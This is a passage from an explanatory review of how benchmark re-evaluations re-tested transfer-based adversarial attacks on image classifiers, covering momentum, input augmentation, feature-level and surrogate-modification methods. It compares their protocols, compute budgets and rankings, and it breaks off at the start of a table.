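# Re-evaluations of transfer attacks on image classifiers, and which claimed gains survived

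## What transfer attacks claim and how the claims are re-tested

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial image is a picture with small pixel changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier assign the wrong label. Anyone with access to the network's internals can easily compute these changes from its gradients, which indicate how to adjust each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target network, called the victim model, so they compute the adversarial image on a different network, called the surrogate model. The image often fools the victim too. The attack needs no trial queries, so the victim's operator has no suspicious traffic to notice beforehand. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to take the attack seriously.

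*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects and sorts more than a hundred published methods for making adversarial images transfer more often. Most of the evidence for each method comes from its inventors. Since 2022, a few studies have re-run many of the methods under a single protocol, and their results often differ from the original claims.

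The studies use different terms for the surrogate and victim. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark TA-Bench, calls the surrogate a "substitute model". Other papers call the surrogate the "source" and the victim the "target". The setting varies less. Both models are usually trained on ImageNet, a public dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and they differ in architecture. In TA-Bench, the attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data, not even how it resizes and crops incoming images.

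The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 16/255 the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 16, about 6% of the range.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim gives the adversarial image any label other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the victim gives the image a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Zhao and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the easiest, so targeted attacks are strictly harder. Many directions, even random ones, can push an image out of its class, but few push it into a specific other class. Most methods and most re-evaluations are untargeted.

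### The update that the methods modify

Most transfer attacks are variations on one short loop, the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. Slightly simplified from the notation of Wang and colleagues, one step of it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) ) ), starting from x₀ = x.

Here x is the clean image, y its true label, xₜ the adversarial image after t steps, and f the surrogate. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the true label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each of these rates, +1 or −1. The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is further than ε from its clean value back to that limit. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps, α is commonly set to 1.6/255, so that a pixel value pushed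 the same way at every step ends exactly at the limit.

If three pixels have values 120, 64 and 200, and the gradient at the clean image is (0.06, −0.03, 0.01), I-FGSM uses only the signs (+, −, +) and moves the values to 121.6, 62.4 and 201.6. The loss is six times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the third, yet both move by 1.6. These changes are well within the limit of 16, so the projection doesn't change the values.

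In 2018 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues added momentum to this loop. Their method, MI-FGSM, has become the usual baseline. It keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The running sum starts at g₀ = 0. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step, and a common value is 1, which keeps all of it. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every step the same total weight in the running sum, however steep the loss is at that step.

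The first step on the three pixels is the same as before. The gradient's absolute values add up to 0.10, so g₁ = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), with the same signs as the gradient. Suppose the gradient at the new image is (0.02, 0.01, −0.02). I-FGSM uses only this gradient and moves the pixels by its signs (+, +, −), to 123.2, 64.0 and 200.0, which returns the second and third to their starting values. MI-FGSM divides the new gradient by 0.05, the sum of its absolute values, and adds the result, (0.4, 0.2, −0.4), to g₁. This gives g₂ = (1.0, −0.1, −0.3), with signs (+, −, −), so the pixels move to 123.2, 60.8 and 200.0. The second pixel keeps falling because its earlier gradient was larger than the new, opposite one, while the third reverses because its earlier gradient was smaller.

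The case for momentum is that two networks with similar accuracy can have very different boundaries between classes. An attack that closely follows one network's gradients can end in a local optimum that exists only on that network, and smoothing the direction makes this less likely. Wang and colleagues ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM for ten steps on a surrogate ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. MI-FGSM raised the VGG-16 figure to 57.9%. Later methods are meant to close the rest of the gap.

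The name "PGD" also refers to different versions of the basic loop. Zhao and colleagues use it for a baseline that, as they write it, starts from the clean image and is the same as I-FGSM, while TA-Bench uses it for the version that starts from a random point near the clean image.

### Five families, by the part they change

TransferAttackEval, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, sorts attacks into five families based on the update formula. Four families each change one part of the update, and the fifth does not use the update.

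Gradient stabilization changes how gradients add up across steps, and MI-FGSM is the standard example.

Input augmentation transforms the image before it enters the surrogate, so the loss becomes L(f(T(xₜ)), y), where T is a random transformation that should leave the image recognizable. The earliest of these methods, DI (diverse inputs), resizes the image at random and pads its edges with some probability. TI (translation-invariant) shifts the image, SI (scale-invariant) multiplies its pixel values by a constant, and Admix blends in a little of an image from another class. Each method can transform several copies of the input at each step and average their gradients, which requires one gradient computation per copy.

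A feature-level attack replaces the loss on the surrogate's class scores with one on its intermediate features, because features in the middle layers are thought to be less specific to one network than the final scores. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) pushes the surrogate's intermediate features away from those of the clean image, concentrating on the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision.

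Surrogate modification methods change the surrogate network but keep the same loop. Some retrain the surrogate, while others, such as the skip gradient method (SGM), change only how gradients flow back through it. Each block in a ResNet has a main path and a shortcut around it. SGM shrinks the gradient through the main path, so a larger share of the total comes through the shortcuts.

In a generative attack, the attacker trains a second network, G, on extra images to fool a fixed classifier. G then produces the perturbation for any new image in one pass, with no loop at attack time, and clipping brings the perturbation within ε. GAP, from 2018, is the earliest generative attack in TransferAttackEval.

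There is some evidence that these families reflect real similarities between attacks. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an adversarial image. It identified the right attack 60% of the time and the right family 76% of the time. The family figure must be at least as high as the attack figure, because identifying the right attack also identifies the right family. But if both figures come from the same classifier, about 38% of its mistakes were still within the right family, compared with about 17% if the mistakes were random.

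Other benchmarks group the attacks differently. TA-Bench has four groups, with augmentation and momentum combined in one, and feature-level losses and changes to the backward pass combined in another. Wang and colleagues have six because they put attacks on several surrogates at once in a separate group. Zhao and colleagues leave those attacks out, arguing that any attack can be run on several surrogates.

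Variance tuning (VT) is hard to classify. At each step, it samples random points around the current image, averages their gradients, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the ordinary gradient as a correction. TransferAttackEval treats it as input augmentation with random noise. Wang and colleagues class it as a gradient method, and Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) in effect do the same in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, where they call the group "optimization-based". TA-Bench lists it under gradient computation. The formulas as Wang and colleagues print them support the augmentation reading, because the subtracted gradient cancels the ordinary one, leaving the average gradient over noisy copies of the image. Li and colleagues themselves borrow VT's uniform noise and list it among their input augmentations.

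How a method is grouped matters because benchmarks tend to rank methods within a group. In TransferAttackEval, the natural comparison for VT is DI with the same number of copies. Among the gradient methods, the closest comparison is MI-FGSM, which VT can beat much more easily because it computes many gradients per step while MI-FGSM computes one.

Two unrelated methods share the name PI-FGSM. TA-Bench and TransferAttackEval use it for pre-gradient momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead in the direction of the previous step's gradient. Wang and colleagues use it for patch-wise perturbation, which spreads the part of a pixel's change that exceeds ε over the neighbouring pixels.

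### How a new method usually makes its case

A typical paper introduces an attack, compares it with a few older ones on a few convolutional networks, and reports that the new one transfers best. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks and counted how many attacks each original paper had compared. The median was four and the maximum was 11. None of the 23 papers reported any statistical analysis.

The choice of networks is another weakness. Yu and colleagues object that convolutional networks share architectural biases, so success against several of them is little evidence that an attack will work on a victim of another type. Li and colleagues criticize many papers for testing a new idea only on top of plain I-FGSM, which leaves it unclear whether ordinary augmentation would have brought the same gain. They also criticize many for feeding adversarial images straight into the victim, without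 the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier would apply. When Li and colleagues restored those steps in their own test, the attacks weakened somewhat.

A comparison between attacks can mislead even when the networks are well chosen. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the TransferAttackEval paper, describes a habit of testing a new attack A against an old attack B by comparing A+B with B. For instance, the Admix paper compared Admix plus SI, both input augmentations, with SI alone. This shows that adding Admix to SI helps, which is not very surprising given the extra work, but not whether to use Admix instead of SI. The TI paper did the same with DI.

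The other recurring fault is comparing attacks under unequal settings. SI, VT and Admix average the gradients of several input copies by default, but their papers compared them with versions of DI and TI that used only one copy. Part of any gain could therefore come from the extra gradient computations, which DI could also have used.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (2023), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, reports in its first version under that title that half of the existing studies have the A+B problem. The current version makes a slightly different claim, that only half of the comparisons count as fair. In both versions, the researchers were also motivating their own benchmark. The 2022 version, which had an earlier title, is easier to check because a table records, for each of the 23 papers, whether it compared its method directly with another from the same family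 (A against B).

By a count of that table, ten papers compare their attack with an older one from the same family and thirteen do not. Eight of the thirteen contain no direct comparison with any other attack. The thirteen include five papers (MI, DI, the feature-level attack TAP, SGM and GAP) that introduced the earliest method the benchmark includes in their family, so the list had no older relative to test against. Of the other 18 papers, ten made the comparison. "About half" therefore also holds on this count, at least for these 23 papers, which cover a small part of the hundred-odd methods now in print. The gaps are uneven across families. Every gradient-stabilization and generative paper with an older relative on the list includes a comparison with one, but none of the four later input-augmentation papers (TI, SI, VT and Admix) does, so the original papers give the least help in choosing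 between input-augmentation methods.

Critics disagree about how to re-test the attacks. Zhao and colleagues isolate each attack's core technique and compare it with similar techniques. Li and colleagues think it more reasonable to test augmentations and momentum in combination, since a real attacker would use everything that helps, and a gain that disappears when methods are combined has little practical use. Both positions seem defensible because the tests answer different questions, and a method can easily pass one and fail the other.

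### The protocols side by side

Four of the re-evaluations cover methods from several families, and the table at the end gives their settings. A fifth, *TransferBench*, published in 2025, covers only attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates. It has 17 settings on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and includes victim models trained to resist attack.

The re-evaluations do not all use the same metric. TransferAttackEval and Wang and colleagues report the success rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. Li and colleagues report victim accuracy, the share that the victim classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. In TA-Bench, every victim classifies all the clean images correctly, so a victim accuracy of 40% is simply a success rate of 60%. The conversion needs more care elsewhere. TransferAttackEval chose images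 that its four convolutional networks classify correctly, but the vision transformer it also attacks misclassifies 5.3% of them even without any perturbation.

Yu and colleagues take only the adversarial images that fool the surrogate and measure the share that also fool the victim. They call this the fooling rate, and a higher rate again means a stronger attack. If an attack fools the surrogate on 500 of 1,000 images, and 300 of those 500 also fool the victim, the fooling rate is 60%. The ordinary success rate, measured over all 1,000 images, could be as low as 30%. The two rates are almost equal for attacks that nearly always fool their surrogate, but the fooling rate can make other attacks look stronger than the success rate does.

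The number of iterations and the step size also have to be considered together. In the ten-step protocol of Wang and colleagues, a pixel reaches the perturbation limit only if every step pushes it in the same direction. TA-Bench sets the limit at 8/255 and takes 100 steps of 1/255, so a pixel can reach the limit after eight steps, leaving 92 more to rearrange the pattern. A method that makes quick early progress looks better under the ten-step protocol than under TA-Bench.

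The preprint's abstract gives the number of models in TA-Bench as 25, but the NeurIPS abstract by Li and colleagues gives it as 10, which matches the main experiments and the table.

| Re-evaluation | Year | Attacks | Surrogates | Victims | Images | Budget (ε) | Iterations | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (TransferAttackEval) | 2022–2023 | 23 | ResNet-50 for the main ranking; 4 convolutional networks within families | 4 convolutional networks, 1 vision transformer, 11 defences | 5,000 | 16/255; some runs at 8/255 | 10 for gradient stabilization, 50 for other iterative attacks | Success rate; higher = stronger attack |
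| Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) | 2023 | more than 30 | 10 | the same 10 | 5,000 | 8/255 | 100 | Victim accuracy; lower = stronger attack |
| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 12 | 7 | 18, of four network types | 5,000 | 16/255 | 40 | Fooling rate; higher = stronger attack |
| Wang and colleagues (TransferAttack) | 2026 | more than 100 | ResNet-50 by default | 7 other networks, 5 defences | 1,000 | 16/255 | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted | Success rate; higher = stronger attack |

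## Comparisons that give every attack the same number of gradient computations

Two re-evaluations removed the advantage in gradient computations that SI, VT and Admix had in their original papers. Zhao and colleagues gave five input augmentations the same number of input copies. Li and colleagues took three methods that average gradients as part of a more elaborate scheme and compared each with a plain attack that used the same augmentation and number of gradients. A simpler attack did better in both tests.

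### Why extra copies help

A random transformation of the image makes the gradient random too. Part of the gradient reflects the image and the surrogate, and the rest comes from whichever transformation the attack happened to draw. Averaging over m transformed copies,

ḡ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(x)), y), with i running from 1 to m,

keeps the first part and shrinks the second. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the random part falls in proportion to 1/√m.

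I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so averaging helps by making the signs more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed over all possible transformations, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The gradient from a single copy then has the same sign as the mean 66% of the time. Averaging the gradients from five copies raises this to 81%, and averaging those from 20 copies raises it to 96%.

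A direction that raises the loss on many versions of an image may depend less on the quirks of one surrogate, and so also work on other networks. This reasoning isn't specific to one transformation, so DI can also be applied to multiple copies of an image, as Admix is. The copies must differ, because 20 identical copies would all give the same gradient.

Each copy of the image needs its own forward and backward pass through the surrogate. A ten-step attack therefore takes 10 backward passes with one copy per step and 200 with 20 copies. An attacker who works offline may not mind the extra computation, but comparing a 200-pass attack with a 10-pass attack can't isolate the effect of the transformation.

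### The five augmentations and their original tests

For Inception-v3, a convolutional network that takes images 299 pixels wide, DI resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels, then pads it to 330. DI uses one such image per step.

TI is meant to average the gradient over shifted copies of the image. To save time, its inventors approximated this average by blurring the gradient of the unshifted image, so TI also needs only one gradient per step. Li and colleagues found that shifting the image works better than blurring the gradient, so papers that used the blurred version as a baseline tested a weaker form of TI.

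SI divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients of the five resulting images.

Variance tuning (VT) computes 21 gradients per step, one for the image itself and 20 for copies with uniform random noise of up to 1.5 times the perturbation budget. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) compared it with MI-FGSM, which computes one per step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VT raised the success rate on the related network Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%.

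Admix adds 20% of an image from another class and then scales the mixture in the same five ways as SI. With three added images, this makes 15 copies per step. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) reported 82.6% on Inception-v4, against 69.4% for SI with five copies, 64.3% for DI with one and 48.8% for TI with one (in its blurred form). The paper described its settings as chosen for a fair comparison, meaning that Admix used the same five scales as SI, but Admix computed three times as many gradients as SI.

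The two papers used the same perturbation budget and number of steps, and they report identical figures for MI-FGSM on Inception-v3, so their results can reasonably be compared. The three attacks that use several copies rank highest. The number of copies can't fully explain this ranking, because VT computes about four times as many gradients as SI and does only slightly better.

Wang and He kept the number of noisy copies at 20, which fixed the number of gradient computations, and widened the noise. Success on ordinary victim models rose until the noise reached 1.5 times the perturbation budget. When they instead fixed the noise and increased the number of copies beyond 20, success improved only slowly.

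The Admix experiments are harder to interpret because success rose as the number of added images went from zero to three, but beyond the first image the number of gradients rose too. Admix computes five gradients per step with one added image, as SI does with none, then ten with two and 15 with three. The first image therefore improved on SI without extra gradients, while the later gains required more. Another control replaced mixing with Cutmix, which pastes a patch of another image into the original. The Admix paper reports that Cutmix, run "with the same procedure", transferred much less well than Admix. If the procedure included the same 15 copies, the way of mixing matters too, not only the amount of computation. Both results support Admix's idea, but neither shows that Admix would beat DI with the same number of gradients.

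Wang and He also combined VT with DI, TI and SI, and the gain then depended on the victim. Averaged over three ordinary victims, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VT added 26 percentage points to plain MI-FGSM but only 5 points when both attacks used the other three augmentations. The combination without VT already succeeded 81% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Against three victims trained to resist attack, the gain stayed at about 16 points. VT still used many more gradient computations in both comparisons, so neither figure isolates the effect of its mechanism.

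### The equal-copy test

Zhao and colleagues ran all five augmentations with the same number of copies. In their clearest example, the surrogate is Inception-v3 and the victim is ResNet-50. VT with 20 copies succeeds on 68.62% of images, about 3 points more than DI with one copy (65.38%), so VT appears to be the better attack. But when DI also uses 20 copies, it reaches 76.46%, about 8 points above VT.

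Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their main experiments five times on 1,000 images, the standard deviation of the success rates was at most 1.3 percentage points.

All five attacks improved as the number of copies grew. Zhao and colleagues used five copies for the main ranking to balance attack strength against computation. The table shows that ranking alongside the figures from the VT and Admix papers. The two columns of success rates use different surrogates and victims, so only the order within each column is comparable.

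| Attack | Gradients per step in the VT and Admix papers | Gradients in ten steps | Success in those papers (surrogate Inception-v3, mean of three ordinary victims) | Success with five copies each, in Zhao and colleagues (surrogate ResNet-50, mean of four victims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 1 | 10 | 44.0% | 72.6% |
| DI | 1 | 10 | 59.5% | 76.2% |
| SI | 5 | 50 | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| VT | 21 | 210 | 66.7% | 72.7% |
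| Admix | 15 | 150 | 79.6% | 62.5% |

Admix falls from first place to last, and DI, the oldest of the five, rises to first. Both results hold on each of the four victim models. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that TI always belongs at the top with DI, but their numbers support this less well. VT beats TI on Inception-v3 (67.1% against 63.0%) and on the vision transformer (35.9% against 34.5%), and VT and TI are practically tied on average.

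Zhao and colleagues reduced every attack to its core technique, and the only setting they list for Admix is the strength of the mixing. They seem to have dropped the original attack's five scaled copies. If so, the test shows that mixing in another image is a weak augmentation by itself, but not how the complete attack would perform with the same number of gradient computations. Admix's rank also differs between studies.

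Zhao and colleagues also changed SI to draw each scale at random between 0.1 and 1. The original version halves the pixel values for each successive copy, so it can't produce 20 useful copies because the image is almost black after 19 halvings.

Giving every attack the same number of copies also does not ensure that all are equally well tuned. The resizing range in DI, the shift range in TI and the amount of noise in VT still have to be chosen, and different choices might change the order in the middle of the table. DI's lead over VT with 20 copies would be harder to explain by tuning, because VT used the noise range that Wang and He had picked as best for ordinary victims on the same surrogate, Inception-v3.

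### Does input diversity explain the ranking?

Zhao and colleagues attribute their ranking to input diversity, arguing that an attack transfers better when its copies of the image differ more. They measured diversity as the change that an augmentation causes in the surrogate's raw score for its top class, averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs. DI scored 0.23, far above TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039) and VT (0.000091), while Admix scored −0.035.

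The measure puts DI first and Admix last, as the ranking does, but it wrongly puts SI above VT. SI's value is about four times VT's, yet VT transfers better to all four victim models at perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 8/255.

With only five attacks, even a good match would be weak evidence. By the averages in the table, a random ordering would agree with the measure at least as well about one time in nine. If TI and VT, which are nearly tied, swapped places, the chance would be one in 24.

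The minus sign is a more serious problem. Admix changes the score by about 20 times as much as TI does, so if diversity means the size of the change, Admix should come second. It comes last only because its change is negative. Zhao and colleagues take the fall in the score as a sign that Admix damages the features that belong to the true label, which makes it unsuitable as an augmentation. That may well be right, but it is a different explanation from a lack of diversity. The signed average can also miss large changes, because noise that raises the score on half the images and lowers it on the other half averages out to almost nothing.

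A stronger test would vary the strength of one transformation while keeping the number of copies fixed. Wang and He did this by varying the noise range, and their results support a modest version of the idea. Success on ordinary victim models rose as the copies became more varied, then levelled off. The experiment provides little evidence about why resizing should work better than noise.

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues also compared augmentations using the same number of gradient computations, with a single copy per step for 100 steps. Averaged over their ten surrogates, I-FGSM alone succeeded 8.4% of the time, noise raised this to 10.7%, and scaling raised it to 11.7%. Scaling beat noise on seven of the ten surrogates, but noise won on ResNet-50, which Zhao and colleagues used for their main ranking. Some of the order in that ranking may therefore depend on the surrogate rather than the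 augmentations, which a single diversity score per augmentation would not capture.

### Matched baselines for VT, IR and TAIG

Li and colleagues made a narrower comparison, limited to three methods that already use many gradients per step. Each method's developers added a component to plain gradient averaging and credited the method's success to it. A matched baseline omits that component but keeps the augmentation and the number of backward passes.

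VT's correction is supposed to stabilize the direction of the update. In the version printed in the 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the subtracted gradient cancels the ordinary one exactly. Wang and He's own algorithm takes the correction from the previous step, so the cancellation is incomplete. Before momentum, its direction is

∇L(xₜ) + (1/20) · Σᵢ ∇L(xₜ₋₁ + rᵢ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁),

where each rᵢ is random noise. The matched baseline uses

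(1/20) · Σᵢ ∇L(xₜ + rᵢ).

In Wang and He's settings, a step changes a pixel value by at most 1.6, while the noise changes it by up to 24, so the averages around two successive images should be similar. The main difference between VT and its baseline is then ∇L(xₜ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁), the change in the plain gradient from one step to the next. Averaging is meant to smooth out this kind of local change, so there is some reason to expect the extra term to hurt.

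Interaction reduction (IR) is based on the idea that a perturbation transfers badly when its parts depend on one another. Two patches interact if together they raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. IR adds a penalty on such interactions to the loss. Estimating them requires removing random patches of the perturbation and measuring how the loss changes. The baseline for IR also removes random patches and averages the gradients, but omits the penalty.

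TAIG builds on integrated gradients, a technique for finding which pixels drive a classifier's decision. It averages the gradient along a line from a blank image to the actual image, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the two images at that pixel. If the blank image is black, every point on the line is the actual image with its pixel values scaled down, similar to the copies in SI. The multiplication then makes almost no difference to an attack that uses only the sign of each entry, because pixel values are never negative. TAIG also uses uniform noise, so it matches SI less closely, and Li and colleagues therefore gave its baseline both scaling and noise.

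Averaged over the ten surrogates, each of the three baselines left the victims with lower accuracy than the method it was matched to (VT, IR or TAIG). The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. They suggest that these methods may work because of augmentation and averaging. The evidence is fairly strong that, at the settings tested, VT's correction, IR's penalty and TAIG's integrated gradients brought no average gain over a simpler use of the same amount of computation.

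VT, IR or TAIG might still show a gain with better settings. Li and colleagues tuned several other methods on 500 separate images but ran these three with the settings from their original papers. Wang and He chose VT's settings for a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, whereas TA-Bench uses 8/255 and 100 steps. The noise may also have differed. TA-Bench's standard noise goes up to the budget, while VT's goes up to 1.5 times the budget. If the baseline for VT used the standard range, some of the baseline's advantage over VT could come from the smaller noise. An average over ten surrogates can also hide a method's gains on a few of them.

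The test is less informative about the theories behind the methods. Dropping random patches forces each part of a perturbation to work without the others, which is close to what IR's penalty is supposed to achieve. The IR baseline could therefore succeed because it reduces interactions, in which case IR's theory of what makes a perturbation transfer would be right even though the penalty is unnecessary. Settling this would require measuring interactions in the baseline's perturbations. A similar defence of TAIG would be weaker, because with a black starting image and a straight-line path, its signs are almost the same as those from averaging gradients over scaled copies of the image.

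## Comparisons that run every attack to convergence and vary one component

Giving every attack the same number of gradient computations is a fair test when computing time is scarce. An attacker with time to spare would rather run each attack until further steps stop helping. Zhao and colleagues did this when comparing attacks within a family, running each for up to 100 steps and plotting its success rate against the number of steps. They also varied other settings, such as the network layer that a feature-level attack disrupts.

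### Why ten steps favour fast methods

According to *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024), ten steps became the standard after the MI-FGSM paper used them. Any fixed number of steps can make a comparison unfair because attacks converge at different speeds. Suppose attack A reaches a 60% success rate at step 10 and stays there, while attack B reaches 50% at step 10 and 75% at step 50. A ten-step test ranks A first, although B is stronger when given more steps. If A instead peaks at step 10 and then declines, a 50-step test reports A below its best.

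Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within about ten steps and can then get worse, while the other iterative families need longer. Their main ranking therefore uses ten steps for gradient stabilization attacks and 50 for the other iterative attacks.

Momentum's measured benefit seems to depend heavily on the number of steps. In the ten-step test by Wang and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 surrogate, MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM on VGG-16 by 21 percentage points. In the main ranking by Zhao and colleagues, which also used a ResNet-50 surrogate, momentum beat the plain baseline on the closely related VGG-19 by only 5 points (78.1% against 72.7%). The baseline there probably ran for 50 steps, but the studies also used different images.

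Attacks run to convergence can still use very different amounts of computation. A ten-step momentum attack computes ten gradients per image, while a 50-step augmentation attack with five copies per step computes 250. A real attacker also can't plot success rate against step count, because every point requires the target model's predictions. The attacker could choose a stopping point using a second model of their own, but it may not be the best one for the target.

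Later papers differ in how many steps they use. *RobustBlack* (2024) keeps the default ten for nearly all of its ten transfer attacks, and Wang and colleagues (2026) still use ten for untargeted attacks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps for attacks without momentum and ten for attacks with momentum, to avoid the later decline. Ten steps can also be enough for a new method. The attack proposed in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) improves only slightly from the seventh step onwards.

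### Looking back and looking ahead

The three gradient-stabilization attacks in TransferAttackEval are MI, NI (Nesterov iterative) and pre-gradient PI. Without the normalization, their running sums are:

MI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ)

NI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ + α · gₜ)

Pre-gradient PI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ + α · ∇L(xₜ₋₁))

MI, NI and pre-gradient PI all use past gradients through the momentum term μ · gₜ. MI computes the new gradient at the current image. NI first shifts the image in the direction of the running sum of gradients and computes the new gradient there, so that the attack can change direction before momentum makes it overshoot. Pre-gradient PI also shifts the image first, but only in the direction of the most recent gradient.

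In the earlier three-pixel example, the running sum after two steps was (1.0, −0.1, −0.3) and the most recent normalized gradient was (0.4, 0.2, −0.4). NI would look ahead to an image whose second pixel is slightly darker. Pre-gradient PI would make that pixel slightly brighter, because it doesn't use the first gradient.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, all three attacks converged within about ten steps. Running them longer did not reliably improve the success rate and sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with three other surrogates and with a vision transformer as the victim. They call the decline overfitting, by analogy with a model that learns the peculiarities of its training data. In targeted attacks, MI and NI also declined and never reached 3%, while pre-gradient PI eventually reached 9.4% on average.

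Zhao and colleagues then varied only the number of past gradients used for looking ahead, from 1 (pre-gradient PI) through 2, 10 and 50 to 100 (NI). Success fell as the number rose. A likely reason is that with μ = 1 old gradients keep their full weight in the sum, so NI looks ahead in a direction that depends heavily on images from much earlier iterations.

In the main ranking, pre-gradient PI beats MI and NI on all four victims. NI beats MI on the three convolutional networks but not on the vision transformer (31.1% against 31.4%). PI, the newest method in this family, kept its advantage under a fair test. Among the augmentations, the oldest method, DI, came first.

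### Which features to disrupt

Feature-level attacks differ in how they measure changes in the surrogate's features. The activation attack (AA) reduces the distance between the image's features and those of an image from another class, weighting every feature equally.

TAP and ILA use both features and the cross-entropy loss. TAP maximizes the cross-entropy loss together with the distance from the clean image's features in all layers, and penalizes abrupt variation in the perturbation. ILA first runs an ordinary cross-entropy attack, then enlarges the resulting change in the features while keeping its direction.

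FIA and NAA weight features by importance. FIA masks random pixels of the clean image and computes the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to each feature. It averages these gradients over many masked copies (30 in TransferAttackEval), which should preserve the features that matter to the object and suppress those that matter only by accident. If the true-class score depends 50 times as strongly on one feature as on another, changing the first counts 50 times as much in FIA's objective as changing the second by the same amount, whereas a plain distance would weight the two changes equally. NAA replaces the averaged gradient with neuron attribution, which divides the surrogate's output among individual features, and uses an approximation to reduce computation.

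FIA and NAA did best, with average success rates of 86.2% and 83.0% over the four undefended victim models. ILA reached 74.4% and TAP 58.2%, while AA, at 48.9%, did worse than the plain baseline, at 54.3%. TAP also did worse than the baseline on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, despite its higher average.

Zhao and colleagues attribute AA's failure to its lack of a cross-entropy term. This can't be the whole reason, because FIA's attack loss also uses only features, with information about the true class entering through the weights. AA also moves towards another image instead of away from the original. The results are good evidence for FIA and NAA as complete attacks, but testing the weighting alone would mean running FIA with and without its weights.

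The choice of layer also affects an attack's success. ResNet-50 has four stages of layers, labelled conv2_x to conv5_x. The second stage, conv3_x, always gave the best results for the four attacks that disrupt a single layer, and the last stage did much worse than the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last stage is too specific to one network, while the first mostly captures colours and textures. A paper that runs an older attack on the last stage could therefore report a large gain for a new attack whose only advantage is a better choice of layer.

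### Changing the surrogate

A ResNet block with input z outputs z + F(z), where F is the main path. In one dimension, backpropagation through the block multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′(z). SGM changes this factor to 1 + γF′(z), with γ = 0.5 in TransferAttackEval. The part of the gradient that passes through the main paths of three blocks therefore gets one eighth of its usual weight.

LinBP changes the backward pass through ReLU, the activation function in most convolutional networks. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Its gradient is also zero for negative values, so no information flows back through those units. From a chosen layer onwards, LinBP computes the gradient as if ReLU left negative values unchanged too.

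The other methods need more than a different backward pass:

- RFA uses a surrogate with adversarial training, meaning that the network has learned from adversarial images to resist them. One version allows only very small perturbations during training (a Euclidean size of 0.1), and the other allows 8/255 per pixel value.
- IAA replaces ReLU with Softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, and changes the weights of the shortcuts. It tunes both so that the attack pushes images away from regions where natural images are common.
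- DSM trains a new surrogate to reproduce another network's full set of class probabilities instead of single labels, on images that combine patches of several pictures.

RFA with the very small training perturbations has a higher average success rate than IAA (87.0% against 83.2%), although Zhao and colleagues name IAA as the best of this family. IAA has the highest success rates on DenseNet-121 (99.5%) and VGG-19 (99.2%), but this version of RFA beats it on Inception-v3 (89.2% against 83.9%) and on the vision transformer (63.1% against 50.2%). RFA with the larger training perturbations falls below the plain baseline on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 but has the family's highest success rate on the vision transformer (73.3%).

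A surrogate doesn't have to be a good classifier. Zhao and colleagues compared modified ResNet-50 surrogates on their attack success against DenseNet-121, their accuracy on clean images, and their difference from DenseNet-121, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' output features. The divergence is larger when the outputs are less alike.

| Surrogate | Success on DenseNet-121 | Surrogate's accuracy | Difference from the victim |
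|---|---|---|---|
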